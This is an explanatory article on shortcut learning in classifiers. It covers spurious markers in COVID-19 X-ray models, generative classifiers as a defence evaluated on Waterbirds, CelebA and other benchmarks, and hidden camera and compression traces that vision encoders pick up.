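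The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital. Every systematic difference between the two sources therefore coincided with the diagnosis. A network could get a perfect score by identifying each X-ray's source, as in Torralba and Efros's game Name That Dataset, without learning anything about lungs.

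The networks did very well on new X-rays from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the researchers worked, described this as accuracy falling by half. That description is easy to misread, because the measure was the probability that a randomly chosen positive X-ray gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks presumably lost half of their margin above 0.5.

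DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish X-rays, where they expected fewer spurious links because the positive and negative cases came from the same region. These networks failed in the same way on the other collection, and so did simpler networks. The problem remained when networks were tested only on cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, which rules out the possibility that they failed because the Spanish patients' lungs looked healthy.

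To see what differed between the sources, the researchers trained a CycleGAN to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and back. CycleGAN changes images to match its target collection, which is dangerous when translating brain scans, where it adds or removes tumours, but useful for this comparison. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed the letters that mark the patient's left or right side and altered the brightness of the borders.

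The CycleGAN had no access to the classifiers, so its changes show how the collections differ, not which features a classifier uses. DeGrave and colleagues ran the classifiers on the altered X-rays and found that the alterations reliably changed the outputs. This doesn't identify which change was responsible. Chu and colleagues found that CycleGAN can hide a faint pattern in its output, and a classifier could in principle respond to such a pattern rather than to the letters that people notice.

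In a simpler and decisive test, the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray by hand, changing nothing else. In their published pair, the swap divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive patient and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had a larger effect on the positive X-ray, and only four did on the negative one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive collection, multiplied the odds by about 700.

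A good result at an outside hospital would not have shown that the networks relied on signs of disease, because some shortcuts work there too. Patient position differed between positive and negative cases in both collections. Networks can also infer a patient's sex from an X-ray at a new hospital, which would improve their predictions if men and women had different rates of infection. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease, though they did not measure that share directly.

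According to the Allen School, doctors probably used such systems rarely or never, although several hospitals had installed one. Shortcuts can be less visible than a letter. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can act as shortcuts. Checks for shortcuts are still not routine. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, published in March 2026, describes another COVID-19 classifier and acknowledges that nobody tested it for reliance on markers or borders.

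### Why a classifier can stop at one cue

A classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given a picture x. Its training loss for each picture is −log p(y|x) for the correct label, and the strength with which that picture pushes up the correct label's score is

1 − p(y|x)

Suppose that most waterbirds in a collection appear in front of water, and the classifier has learned to recognise water. It may then give the correct label 99% probability on these photos, so the training signal from each is only 1% of its maximum strength. These photos therefore do almost nothing to teach the classifier to recognise the bird itself. The few photos of waterbirds on land still produce a strong signal, but a large network can memorise them individually.

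A generator that receives labels learns p(x|y), the probability of the whole picture given the label. If b is the background and d the bird, its loss is

−log p(x|y) = −log p(b|y) − log p(d|b, y)

Learning about water reduces only the left-hand term, so the other term stays large until the model can also account for the bird, even if the label is already obvious.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) measured this difference on online comments labelled as toxic or harmless. In an ordinary classifier, the training signal from comments that fitted the spurious link soon vanished. In the generative model, the signal stayed about as strong for comments that fitted the link as for those that didn't, and it grew slightly.

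### Using a generator as a classifier

A model of p(x|y) can also assign labels. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y)p(y), so the best label is the one under which the picture is most probable, after allowing for how common each label is. A diffusion model doesn't give this probability directly, but its denoising error is a usable substitute:

1. Add random noise to the picture.
2. Have the model predict the noise, once with each possible label.
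3. Repeat this with other random noise, and choose the label with the lowest average error.

Li and colleagues used 100 noise samples for most of their image tests. Choosing between two labels for one picture therefore takes 200 runs of the network, while an ordinary classifier needs one. For text, they used a language model that receives the label before the comment.

They compared this method with an ordinary classifier and three methods designed to resist shortcuts, on five benchmarks. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. Camelyon contains tissue slides, and its test slides come from a new hospital. FMoW contains satellite photos from different regions and years, and CivilComments contains online comments. The hard tests count only results from the new hospital or from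 the group with the worst results. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Usual test, ordinary classifier | Usual test, generative | Hard test, ordinary classifier | Hard test, best non-generative method | Hard test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
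| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative method did best on all five hard tests, but its lead over the best rival varied widely, and on CelebA it was half a percentage point. On CivilComments, the method lost nearly 11 points on the usual test. One rival normally uses pictures labelled for the spurious feature but was run without them here.

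The diffusion model was about 15 times as large as the smallest image classifier, but size probably does not explain the gap in scores, since larger classifiers did not close it. Pretraining explains part of the Waterbirds result, because the network that compressed pictures for the diffusion model had been trained on other data. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple method fitted to Waterbirds alone, the score on the hard test fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, which is still almost twice the best rival's score. On Camelyon, the same replacement raised the hard-test score from 90.8% to 93.8%.

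Training a classifier to also generate comments without labels did not improve its score on the hard test. It scored 35.4%, against 35.7% without the additional task, while the model that generated comments from labels scored 61.4%. That model's advantage seems to depend on comparing how well each label explains the input, not simply on better features learned through generation.

### When the advantage disappears

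A generative classifier learns both the real cue and the spurious one, so its accuracy still depends on how it weights them. Li and colleagues studied this with artificial data in which the label y was +1 or −1. The real cue was y plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the spurious cue was a number B whose sign matched the label 90% of the time. Another 1,024 numbers were pure noise. They compared linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that models each class as a normal distribution, with logistic regression, an ordinary classifier.

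With σ = 0.15, the generative method relied very little on the spurious cue after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. With σ = 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression, both on average and on the examples where the spurious cue points to the wrong class.

With unlimited data, one can calculate why. The generative method gives a score of 2/σ² for each unit of the real cue, and the spurious cue adds or subtracts

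1.6B / (0.36B²) × B ≈ 4.4

Here 1.6B is the distance between the two classes' averages, and 0.36B² is the variance within a class. At σ = 0.15 the real cue typically contributes 89 points, so the spurious cue's 4.4 points hardly matter. At σ = 0.6 the real cue typically contributes 5.6 points, and when the spurious cue is misleading, the classifier is wrong 37% of the time.

The correct contribution for a cue that is right 90% of the time is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and using it would reduce those errors to 16%. The generative method gives the cue twice that weight because it treats a two-valued number as if it followed a bell curve. Having to model everything is therefore a disadvantage when the model of the spurious cue is wrong. Modern diffusion models are far more flexible, but the example shows that a generative objective alone doesn't guarantee protection against spurious cues.

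Results on other kinds of change are mixed. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested classifiers on pictures that grew snowier or more cartoon-like. A diffusion classifier's accuracy fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 7 and 5 for two ordinary transformers. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025), a diffusion classifier beat all but one of the ordinary classifiers on sketches, while another type of generative classifier had an advantage on only one of five altered test sets. The argument about objectives predicts an advantage only when the link between a cue and a label is broken, as in Waterbirds. Snow and cartoon styles instead change how the whole picture looks.

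A generative classifier can also draw samples, which seem to offer a direct view of what it has learned. Li and colleagues repeatedly drew a blond person from the same starting noise during training on CelebA. In the last version the person was a man, which suggests that the model had weakened its link between blond hair and women. But they also show that samples can be thoroughly misleading. Take a generative classifier p(x|y) and mix it with an unrelated generator that ignores the label:

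p̃(x|y) = λp(x|y) + (1 − λ)p_other(x)

The added part is the same for every label, so the mixture makes the same decisions. If λ is 0.01 and the other generator draws churches, 99% of the samples are churches.

A feature in the generated images is evidence of a shortcut only if it appears more often with one label than with another. Li and colleagues write that drawing a feature is enough to show that the classifier uses it, but their own formula contradicts this, since the churches have no effect on any decision. A test on altered photos, like the swap of X-ray markers, is more direct.

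### Traces of the camera

All these methods depend on someone recognising a suspicious feature in a picture, but some shortcuts are invisible. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) examines traces that cameras and image software leave in the pixels. It tests vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other systems to use.

Such traces can indicate what a photo shows. In a large collection of captioned web photos, football pictures tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To find out whether networks use such links, Stojnić and colleagues created one in ImageNet. They defined 22 combinations of JPEG compression settings and assigned one to each class. They saved a chosen share of the photos with their class's settings and the rest with random settings.

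Strengthening the planted link between compression settings and object classes made the trained network better at identifying compression settings but worse at recognising objects in ordinary photos. Its accuracy rose on test photos with the same link. When every training photo followed the link, the network's internal features clearly separated the compression settings of two example classes but hardly separated the classes themselves. The network also became better at detecting resizing and camera make, although nobody had planted links with either. It seems to have learned to detect faint pixel traces in general.

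Naturally occurring links between camera settings and subject have a similar but weaker effect. Stojnić and colleagues selected three sets of 6.4 million web photos in which this link was weaker than usual, typical or stronger than usual. Encoders trained on the set with the strongest link were the most easily misled by camera differences and the worst at recognising objects.

Blurring photos, shifting their colours and converting some to greyscale during training made a network less sensitive to the traces and raised its accuracy on ImageNet sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. For encoders that were already trained, the researchers trained an additional layer against a small classifier trained to identify the compression settings, much as a generator trains against a discriminator. Although this training used only JPEG settings, it reduced sensitivity to other traces too. Sensitivity to the traces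 does help an encoder tell generated pictures from photographs.

Stojnić and colleagues also looked for signs that a diffusion model copies such traces from its training pictures. They trained an encoder on Stable Diffusion pictures, all saved with identical high-quality JPEG settings. The encoder was about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on real photos. They suggest that Stable Diffusion reproduces traces linked to the subjects in its training data.

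Training with only one compression setting could also explain the result. In the experiment with the planted link, the encoder that could barely detect compression had trained on photos with randomly varied settings, which would train it to ignore them. The other encoder was trained on Stable Diffusion's pictures, which all had the same setting, so it might have remained sensitive to compression even if the pictures contained no copied traces. Saving the generated pictures with random settings before training would remove this difference.
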